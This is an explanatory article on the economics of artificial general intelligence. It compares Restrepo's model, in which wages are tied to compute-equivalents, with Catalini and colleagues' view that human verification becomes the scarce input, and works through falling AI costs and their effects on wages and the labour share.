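# The economics of AGI: cheap machine work, human wages and the scarcity of human checking

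## What changes when thinking no longer depends on human brains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. The economics of AGI is the study of how such a technology would affect production, pay and the division of income between workers and owners. Until now, firms have had to hire people to do their thinking. If they can buy the same thinking as compute, meaning chips, data centres and the energy to run them, it is unclear what a person's work would be worth.

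### What economists mean by AGI

The definition above is essentially the one that the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo uses in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for doing any job by machine, with compute as the ingredient. A country could have AGI and still leave much of its work to people if running the machines cost more than it saved. AGI is distinct from "transformative AI", which refers to the size of AI's effect on the economy, and from superintelligence, a system that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Restrepo's definition also covers physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machinery. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines AGI by cognitive work alone and adds capable robots as a separate assumption.

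Whether a given system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be settled because there was not enough evidence that machines had actually replaced labour. The systems tested are now out of date, but high test scores still cannot settle whether AGI in the economic sense has arrived.

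### Why human thinking was scarce

Human thinking depends on a body that needs food, sleep and somewhere to live. Raising and schooling a skilled worker takes about two decades, and nobody can copy that worker. A hospital that has one excellent radiologist and wants two must find or train another.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as synthetic labour that works without fatigue, runs in many places at once and can be copied almost instantly, at a low marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Each copy needs a computer to run on, but companies can build more computers.

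Restrepo cites rough estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. All the world's computers together managed about 10^15 in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and, by an estimate made in 2023, 10^21. Taken literally, the last figure equals between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The case for abundant machine thinking therefore depends on growth in compute beyond that level. It also depends on software, because a count of operations does not measure how much useful work a program gets out of them.

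Korinek argues that land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution, and populations grew until an extra worker earned bare subsistence. Industry then made capital easy to accumulate while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the scarce input. Wages rose along with output, which increased roughly twenty-fold in the advanced countries. On this account, people today earn well above subsistence largely because labour is scarce relative to other inputs, and AGI would remove that scarcity.

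### How output turns into pay

A *production function* is a rule linking inputs to output, such as how many loaves a bakery can make with a given number of ovens and bakers. The *marginal product* of labour is the extra output from one more worker, and in a competitive market its value sets the wage. If another baker adds 20 loaves an hour, a bakery will pay up to the value of 20 loaves for an hour's work, and rival bakeries will bid the wage up to about that level.

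Inputs are *complements* when more of one makes the other more useful, as ovens do for bakers. They are *substitutes* when one can replace the other, as a kneading machine can replace kneading by hand. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example of complements from computing, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The *labour share* is the fraction of total income that people receive for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, compute and land.

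The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When studying income shares, economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The usual textbook case has an elasticity of exactly 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, for instance

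Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, works out at (2/3)Y/L. Multiplying by the number of workers gives a total wage bill of (2/3)Y. Labour therefore receives two thirds of output however much capital there is.

For example, with 1,000 units of capital and 1,000 workers, output is 1,000 and workers receive 667. If capital rises to 8,000, output doubles to 2,000 and the wage doubles too. Each unit of capital earns a quarter of what it did before, so its owners have eight times as much capital but only twice the income. Workers and capital owners therefore keep the same shares of output.

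The offset is not exact with any other elasticity. The table shows the same eightfold increase in capital from the same starting point, with only the elasticity changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (any elasticity) | 1,000 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1,412 | 1.33 | 94% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2,000 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 2,590 | 1.07 | 41% |
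| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 3,333 | 0.67 | 20% |

Output grows most when machines can simply stand in for people, but workers then gain nothing. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, the wage rises by about 60 per cent, although labour's share of income falls steeply. The results therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not estimated precisely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 for substitution between different tasks and acknowledge estimates both above and below 1.

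### Jobs as bundles of tasks

For two decades, economists studying how computers change jobs such as a bank clerk's have mostly worked with tasks rather than the coarser categories of "capital" and "labour". In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, whereas a skill is something a worker has. A job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves some of them from people to machines, and the job that remains may pay more or less than before.

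The approach goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which argued that computers could do routine tasks, meaning those a machine can carry out by following explicit programmed rules. These included bookkeeping calculations but not driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, since nobody could write down how people do either. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell."

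Their model is compact enough to give in full:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computers, L_N is non-routine labour and β is a fraction between 0 and 1. Computers are *added* to routine labour, so the two are perfect substitutes, and cheaper computers lower pay for routine work. Non-routine labour *multiplies* the result, so cheaper computers make it more valuable. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this pattern. Labour moved out of routine tasks from the 1970s onwards, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest, and the model could account for about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

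According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 theory of growth describes a race between displacement, as machines take over existing tasks, and reinstatement, as new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. The gain from displacement comes partly from the difference in how fast people and machines improve. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's in key US sectors. Over thirty years, a 3-point gap multiplies machines' productivity relative to workers' by about 2.4.

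### From routine work to measurable work

Machines can now drive in city traffic and read handwriting because engineers trained neural networks on examples and scored the results, without writing out the rules. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that older software automates what people can specify, while the newer kind automates what they can verify. Karpathy reasons, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, that a network needs to practise, so it must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and receive a score.

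In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, another AI researcher, lists what makes a task good for such practice. People agree on what a right answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and it ranks answers by degree. A sudoku meets most of these conditions, while a proposed diet falls far short because it takes a moment to invent and years to test. Wei supports the "law" by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore covers few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

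Catalini and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy. They draw the boundary of automation between work whose success can be measured with data and metrics and work that nobody can yet measure. In their view, prestige and years of training offer no protection. In 2003 computers raised the demand for graduates, but Catalini and colleagues cite research finding that language models most affect highly educated, well-paid professionals. The boundary also moves, because every new sensor, data set or test makes more work measurable.

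"Verify" has two meanings here. Wei uses it for scoring that a machine can do by itself. Catalini and colleagues use it only for a person checking, after the automatic tests have run, whether the output is what anyone wanted. Once a check becomes automatic, as with a software test, they count it as ordinary machine work.

### Wages, the labour share and employment

Wages, the labour share (the fraction of income paid for work) and the number of people with jobs are different outcomes, though people often confuse them. The average wage equals output per worker times the labour share. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the average wage is 60. If output per worker rises to 150 while the labour share falls to 45 per cent, the average wage rises to 67.5, so workers earn more even though they receive a smaller share of income.

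The task approach helps to explain why wages and the labour share can move differently. When a machine takes over a task, the entire wage bill for that task passes to capital, even if the saving is tiny. The labour share therefore depends heavily on how many tasks machines take over. Wages depend more on how much cheaper those tasks become and how quickly the supply of machines can expand. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 12 per cent of the economy's work in 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by about 36 per cent. If firms could get all the machines they wanted at an unchanged rental price, the average wage would be 5.5 per cent higher than without AI. With a more realistic supply of capital, the rental price rises and the wage gain is only 1.9 per cent.

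When demand for certain workers falls, their pay can fall or, if employers are slow to cut pay, some of them can lose their jobs. How long they stay unemployed depends on how easily they can change occupation. In the most extreme of the three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent below their path without AI, wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent above it, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. Multiplying GDP by the labour share suggests that workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, so almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The scenarios come without probabilities.

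### Two opposed answers

Restrepo concludes that people become unnecessary for growth. In his model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and wages stay above zero while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse; in a world with AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed." Catalini and colleagues reply to him by name that humans "will indeed be missed". In their model, people become the limit on growth, because unchecked machine output may be worthless or harmful, and the time people have for checking does not grow with compute. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, enjoyed their paper's ideas but suspected that some of its formal theory was mostly for show, so the argument needs testing apart from its equations. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether enough compute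 can do the checking too. Restrepo assumes it can, since his premise covers all work. Catalini and colleagues think people will still have to do some of it as long as there are things worth wanting that no metric captures.

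## How far the cost of machine work can fall

The forecasts by Restrepo and by Catalini and colleagues both depend on machine work becoming very cheap. Firms will keep people wherever machines cost more, so the pace of automation depends on how fast and how far the cost of machine work falls.

### A formula for the cost of automation

Catalini and colleagues write the cost of automating task *i* as

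c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]

H_i is the complexity of the task, or roughly how much someone would have to measure to tell a good result from a bad one. It is high for business strategy, where success depends on many subtle variables that are costly to observe, and low for adding up a column of invoices. K_C is compute, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is proprietary knowledge, such as an insurer's records of past claims.

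This formula divides a task's complexity by compute times knowledge, so doubling compute halves the cost of every task. It adds public and proprietary knowledge together, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. For a task with a complexity of 1,000, compute of 10, public knowledge of 4 and proprietary knowledge of 1, the cost is 1,000 / (10 × 5), or 20. A competitor without the proprietary data pays 25. If public knowledge then grows to 9, the two costs fall to 10 and 11.1, so owning the data saves 10 per cent instead of 20. According to the paper, firms will still need data of their own before they can automate the most complex tasks.

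A firm automates a task when this cost drops below the wage, w. To see how much of the economy that covers, the paper also has a simpler version, which folds compute and knowledge into a single quantity K and lines up all tasks from the easiest (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1):

cost of task i = i/K

automated share = min(1, wK)

The second line follows from the first because i/K is below w whenever i is below wK. With a wage of 0.5 and K at 0.4, machines do the easiest 20 per cent of tasks. If K doubles, they do 40 per cent, and once K reaches 2, they do all of them. A higher wage has the same effect as more compute, because each automated task then saves the firm more.

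Catalini and colleagues take the wage and the growth of K as given, and some of their result follows from their other assumptions. They assume that tasks are spread evenly along the scale of difficulty and that the hardest task has a finite difficulty, which guarantees full automation at some level of K. They also assume that costs fall by the same proportion for every task and that costs have no floor, so with enough compute any task costs almost nothing. Price data provide evidence on the last two assumptions.

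### How fast the cost of a benchmark score has fallen

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. They estimate that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

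The cost in that example fell about 80-fold a year, well above the average. A steady fall of 13-fold a year would have cut it about 47-fold over the same period. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

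Costs have fallen 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, rather than at the single rate the formula would imply. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. The article also qualifies the comparison with older technologies, because Epoch's data end in 2001 for computing and in 1973 for electricity.

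*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, of 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. The paper also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

These are all prices that customers pay, and they can move differently from the cost of supplying the service. If developers charge a premium early on, the later fall in price overstates the fall in cost. Subsidies would have the same effect. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argues that prices have fallen partly because AI companies are selling at a loss with investors' money.

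### From falling prices to parity with wages

If a machine now costs R times as much as a person for the same task, and its cost falls 13-fold a year, the two costs will be equal after ln(R)/ln(13) years. A machine that costs 5 times the wage would match it in about 7.5 months, and one that costs 100 times the wage in about 1.8 years. These times depend heavily on how fast the cost falls. The two slowest rates in the table come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), a study of AI companies' list prices.

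| Fall in the machine's cost | What the rate measures | Parity from 5 times the wage | Parity from 100 times the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | Cost of a benchmark score, average | 7.5 months | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold a year | The same, two years after models first reach the score | 12 months | 3.0 years |
| 40% a year | List price per token at constant capability | 3.2 years | 9.0 years |
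| 7% a year | List price per token of the same models | 23 years | 66 years |

In the simple model of Catalini and colleagues, if K grew 13-fold a year at an unchanged wage, machines that did 1 per cent of all tasks would do every task within 1.8 years. Benchmark costs have fallen at about that pace since 2023, but automation has not spread nearly that fast, so the 13-fold rate is far from a forecast. Either K grows much more slowly than benchmark costs fall, or real tasks are much less evenly spread than the model assumes. I think most of the difference arises simply because a benchmark answer is not a finished piece of work.

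### Tokens, answers and finished jobs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of an individual model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, because companies released better models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Customers therefore had to keep switching models to get most of the savings. Half of the decline in the price of capability came in February and September 2025, and none came between January and July 2026.

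The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. The estimated fall ranges from 29 to 59 per cent a year, depending on how Zhu treats errors in the capability scale and which benchmarks anchor it. Results on six of those benchmarks look as if some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving these six out barely changes the ranking of models, but it cuts the estimated price fall by more than half under two of the three statistical treatments. In addition, a review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 42 per cent of the questions were invalid on GSM8K, one of the tests that anchor Zhu's scale.

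The cost of a benchmark answer is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, so it can fall faster than the token price if newer models need fewer tokens. Epoch's estimate also follows the cheapest model at each date, whereas Zhu's covers the whole market, which helps explain why the two differ so much.

A finished job costs more than an answer because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which. If failures are independent of one another, the expected cost is

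cost of a finished job = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

If an attempt costs $2, checking it costs $20 and half the attempts succeed, each finished job costs $44. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the job still costs about $40. A firm that could pay a person $30 for the same work would keep the person however cheap the model became. Raising the success rate to 90 per cent, with attempts still at $2, would cut the cost to about $24, so reliability matters much more than the price of tokens for jobs like this one.

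Speed shows the same effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. If each score is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the average time per completed task fell from about 114 minutes to 55, a slightly larger proportional fall than in the time per attempt. But an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so retrying will often take longer than this estimate implies.

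*AutoDataBench* (2026) measures costs in roughly this way for agents that write training tasks for other models. It divides each agent's total spending, including spending on rejected tasks, by the number of usable tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $4.81 per usable task, even though the benchmark rejected most of the tasks it had set at the right difficulty. The figure excludes the cost of the models that tested and judged the tasks. Another agent, GLM-5.3, cost $747 when about $168 would have been normal, because its cache never switched on and it was charged full price for repeated text.

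Repeated text is expensive because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step run reads about 2.5 million tokens in total and a 100-step run about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost, before any discount for caching. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents cost far more than simpler uses of AI for code, and that most of the agents' cost comes from the text they read. On the same problem, the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a firm cannot know in advance what a job will cost even when it knows the price per token.

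It is still unclear whether finished jobs have become cheaper overall. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options. Zhu has since withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. None of this contradicts Epoch's finding about benchmark costs, but it doesn't support extending that finding to finished work.

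### What agents can do on professional work

To compare machines with professionals, *AlphaEval* (2026) estimates a professional's cost by multiplying the hourly wage by the hours a qualified person would need, and then by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance in the United States. Five hours at $60 an hour therefore cost $390. A language model first estimates the hours, and experts then correct the estimate.

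Few agents can yet earn that whole sum. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly and held them to the standards they expect of colleagues. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Their successors were among six models tested in a second round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

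When a model scores 65 per cent, the firm may save less than 65 per cent of the cost, because somebody has to find and fix the missing third. If that takes three of the original five hours, the repair costs $234 and the firm saves at most $156, less whatever it paid for the model. If finding the faults takes as long as doing the work, the firm saves nothing. The sample is small and unusual, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, but the test includes gathering context and handling tools, which most benchmarks leave out.

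Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores are higher than results like these would suggest. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, a point Wei also raised. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by a human standard. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Since the 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks, it probably describes the kinds of work where costs fall fastest.

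The best model is also not always worth buying. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and they chose these fields because strong models are most valuable there. For routine office work, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest model that is good enough, and Epoch's figures are most useful here.

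### Why the cost stays above zero

Part of the cost of automation has little to do with the model. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that, at the costs of the time, US firms could profitably use computer vision for tasks that made up only 23 per cent of the wages they paid for visual tasks. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run.

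Those estimates assumed a firm would pay for a system fitted to its own task. A bakery can now rent a general model that accepts images, which removes much of the development cost. It still has to install cameras, connect them to the model and decide who acts on a warning. Large firms can spread these costs over many workers, so they will often find automation worthwhile years before small firms do.

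Physical work also limits how far costs can fall. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less than the digital parts by 2030. If a project costs $1,000, with $700 for desk work and $300 for the laboratory, a 13-fold fall in the cost of the desk work reduces the total to $354. Another 13-fold fall reduces it only to $304. Mollick (2026) similarly points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

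Computing needs chips, buildings and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. If everything lasted five years and ran continuously, the annual cost before interest would be $8.5 billion, or about $1 an hour for each kilowatt of capacity. Running costs are only about a tenth of this, so even free electricity would save little compared with cheaper or longer-lasting chips.

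A dollar an hour per kilowatt is far below a professional's wage, and one kilowatt can often serve several users at once. But the owner of a data centre will charge what the capacity could earn elsewhere, which may be well above what it cost to build. If one customer will pay $5 an hour for a set of chips, the owner will not rent them out for a job worth $1 an hour, however little electricity the job uses. Catalini and colleagues' formula leaves this out because it treats compute as a stock that lowers the cost of every task at once.

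Competing uses of compute have been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, and that demand for chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that spending is for training new models, which requires the same chips as customers' work. As long as these uses compete for compute, its price can stay high even while each task needs less of it. In Restrepo's model, that price also determines how much a person can earn from their work.

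## Wages when computing power can do all essential work

Restrepo's theory ties wages to what compute could earn in other uses. A person who does a job that would otherwise take compute frees that compute for another use, and the person's pay cannot exceed what that use would earn. The paper dates from October 2025 and is due to appear in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI models, since May 2025. Anyone can check the proofs, so a bias would matter most in the choice of premises.

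### Work by people or by compute

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes the amount that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If α is 100, 1,000 units of compute do the work of 10 people, and adding 5 people brings the total to the work of 15. An infinite α means machines cannot do the work.

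A production function F combines all the kinds of work into total output. Restrepo allows F to take almost any form as long as it has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output. Within one kind of work, people and machines are perfect substitutes, but different kinds can complement each other, as designing and building a house do.

The model assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that every α eventually becomes finite and settles at some positive level, and that total compute grows without limit. Restrepo supports the second assumption with the past growth of computing and an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, compared with about 10^21 in 2023.

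The first premise also covers work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly. It might take a huge amount of compute before patients valued it as much as a human therapist. Restrepo treats this compute requirement, α, as very high but finite.

### Why machines end up in all bottleneck work

A kind of work is a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires the work to expand without limit or become ever more valuable. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed, at a bounded price, while output keeps growing. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as likely bottlenecks, and hospitality, crafts and customer support as likely supplementary work. These are illustrations, and future tastes could change which category any of them belongs to.

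The word "bottleneck" caused some confusion when Restrepo presented the paper. On the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin recall that people at the conference used it for a small step that still needs a person, such as giving an AI a bank account number. Restrepo uses it for whole kinds of work in an economy that grows forever.

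Restrepo defines bottlenecks more broadly than Benzell, who suggests they are the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1 or less. Under the standard constant-elasticity formula, any finite elasticity is enough to meet Restrepo's definition. With an elasticity of 2, output can be written as (√X₁ + √X₂)². If X₂ stays at 1 while X₁ grows from 100 to 10,000, the value of an extra unit of X₂ rises from 11 to 101. X₂ is a bottleneck because its price has no ceiling, even though output can grow without more of it. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would pay for more of it, however rich they became.

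Machines eventually do part of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, output would grow without limit, because machines could do everything else and compute keeps growing. The value of that human work would have to keep rising, because the number of workers would not grow without limit. But a unit of compute does not keep rising in value, because compute is becoming more plentiful, so at some point it would become profitable to move compute into the human-only work.

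This seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain why countries gain from specialising. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for the paper, Restrepo imagines AI making the bread and people making the wine. The supply of bread would keep growing with compute while the supply of wine stayed the same, and people would soon prefer more wine to more bread. Ricardo's principle does not rule out AI making both, because a large enough country can make both goods.

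Some supplementary work may never be automated, because computing power has more valuable uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as the main conclusion of Restrepo's paper, but Restrepo says only that much of today's work *may* be of this kind. If all work is a bottleneck, machines end up doing some of every kind.

### How people's work becomes worth a fixed amount of compute

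Take the case where all work is a bottleneck and machines already do some of each kind. A worker in a job with an α of 100 then adds exactly as much as 100 more units of compute. People and machines form a single pool of resources, Q + H, where Q is now the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Since F has constant returns, doubling the pool doubles output, so

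Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. People add most by doing whichever of their possible tasks would take the most compute, so each skill counts at its highest α. Restrepo calls this the skill's compute-equivalent.

Before AGI, compute and labour could multiply each other, as capital and labour do in the Cobb-Douglas function, and more of one raised the pay of the other. Here they simply add up. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, so a unit of compute earns A and a worker earns

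wage = A × α

Supplementary work that is not automated adds a bounded amount to output. The people who do it earn less than A × α, because firms would use machines at any higher wage. Their jobs may be secure, but their pay cannot keep up with output.

As an example, let A be 1 and let everyone's work together be worth 100 units of compute.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
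| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

No wage falls in this table. Output eventually grows as fast as compute, but the owners of compute receive all of the increase, so labour's share approaches zero. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which data from people's work helps to automate that work. Long-run wages in that model stagnate if automation becomes complete in the limit.

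Labour's share could stay high for some time and then fall quickly. If a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. (Lichtenberg gives 10^18 for all brains combined, but that is the estimate for a single brain.) *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22 in 2025. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI, machines would match the total computing power of human brains after roughly 10 to 14 years. Labour's share would then be about half, and it would fall to 1 per cent in less than five more years. The dates are very rough because the calculation assumes that AGI has arrived by the time machines match brains and that a machine's operations are as useful as a brain's, but the speed of the fall from a half to 1 per cent depends only on the growth rate.

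### What cheaper machine work does to pay

Catalini and colleagues expect pay for measurable work to collapse towards the marginal cost of compute, which itself falls towards zero. In Restrepo's model, a worker also earns what the compute to do the same work would cost, but that cost settles at A × α rather than zero, because the compute could always produce something else.

Better software lowers α, but wages stay the same if α falls by the same factor for every kind of work. Suppose an improvement halves every α. Each unit of compute then gets twice as much done wherever firms use it, so A doubles and the wage is 2A × α/2, the same as before. The same holds for any factor k, because dividing every α by k has the same effect as multiplying compute by k, which in the table above raised output without changing wages. With compute at 900, a tenfold improvement would raise output from 1,000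 to 9,100 while total wages stayed at 100.

Relative wages change when the compute needed to replace workers falls more in some jobs than in others. In a hypothetical economy, 100 writers and 100 builders cannot do each other's jobs, and output is the square root of writing times building. Matching one writer takes 1 unit of compute, and matching one builder takes 4. Output per unit of compute, A, is then 0.25, so the writers earn 25 in total and the builders earn 100. If both compute requirements halve, A doubles and pay does not change. If only the builders' requirement falls, from 4 units to 1, A also doubles, but the builders' pay drops to 50 and the writers' pay rises to 50. The builders' pay falls by only half, although the compute needed to replace them falls by three quarters, because each unit of compute is now twice as valuable.

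These equations imply that, once machines are used in all bottleneck work, cheaper machine work lowers a person's wage only if costs fall unevenly across kinds of work or if some other input, such as land, is scarce. Before that stage, even improvement can temporarily lower some people's pay, but not total wages. Progress has been uneven so far. Roodman and Bye found costs falling about twice as fast in mathematics as in games. The collapse that Catalini and colleagues describe is therefore possible for particular kinds of work, but a general fall in the cost of machine work would not be enough to cause it.

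Wages can also rise. Restrepo has a second version of the model in which compute does scientific research as well, and the resulting technology, Z, multiplies everything the economy produces. Growth then follows

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10 per cent a year, technology improves by 5 per cent a year and output grows by 15 per cent. Better technology makes people more productive too, so the wage becomes Z × A × α and grows by 5 per cent a year, doubling about every 14 years. Labour's share still goes to zero because output grows faster. But the claim that wages stop growing, which press accounts of the paper emphasise, holds only if technology stands still.

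### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy. In a *compute-limited* transition, people already know how to automate a task but must wait for enough compute to make it worthwhile. In an *algorithm-limited* transition, compute is plentiful, and machines take over each task as soon as the software can do it.

The writers and builders show how differently the two paths treat people, even though they end in the same place.

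| Stage | Compute | Output | Writers' pay | Builders' pay | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Compute-limited: building becomes worth automating | 300 | 200 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Compute-limited: later | 800 | 325 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Algorithm-limited: machines can only write | 800 | 300 | 17 | 150 | 167 |
| Algorithm-limited: machines can also build | 800 | 325 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

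On the compute-limited path, the first machines are used for writing. Writers' pay gradually falls and builders' pay gradually rises until it is worth using machines for building too, after which both stay constant. Total wages never fall. Real workers can usually do several tasks, and Restrepo shows that machines take these over in order, starting with the one that needs the least compute. A worker's wage falls while people are leaving that task, then recovers as the remaining tasks become more valuable.

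On the algorithm-limited path, builders' pay triples because everyone needs building work and no machine can do it. Their pay drops by a third the day software learns to build. Restrepo proves that a drop like this always comes when machines learn the last task a group of workers can do. The workers then lose the premium they earned for being the only ones able to do it.

Total wages on this path rise from 100 to 167 and then fall to 125. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, also finds that, with a given stock of capital and labour, wages rise in the early stages of automation and later fall steeply, to the marginal product of capital. So the two papers mostly agree about the case where compute is already plentiful and software limits automation. They seem further apart than they are because Restrepo's compute-limited path has no such fall.

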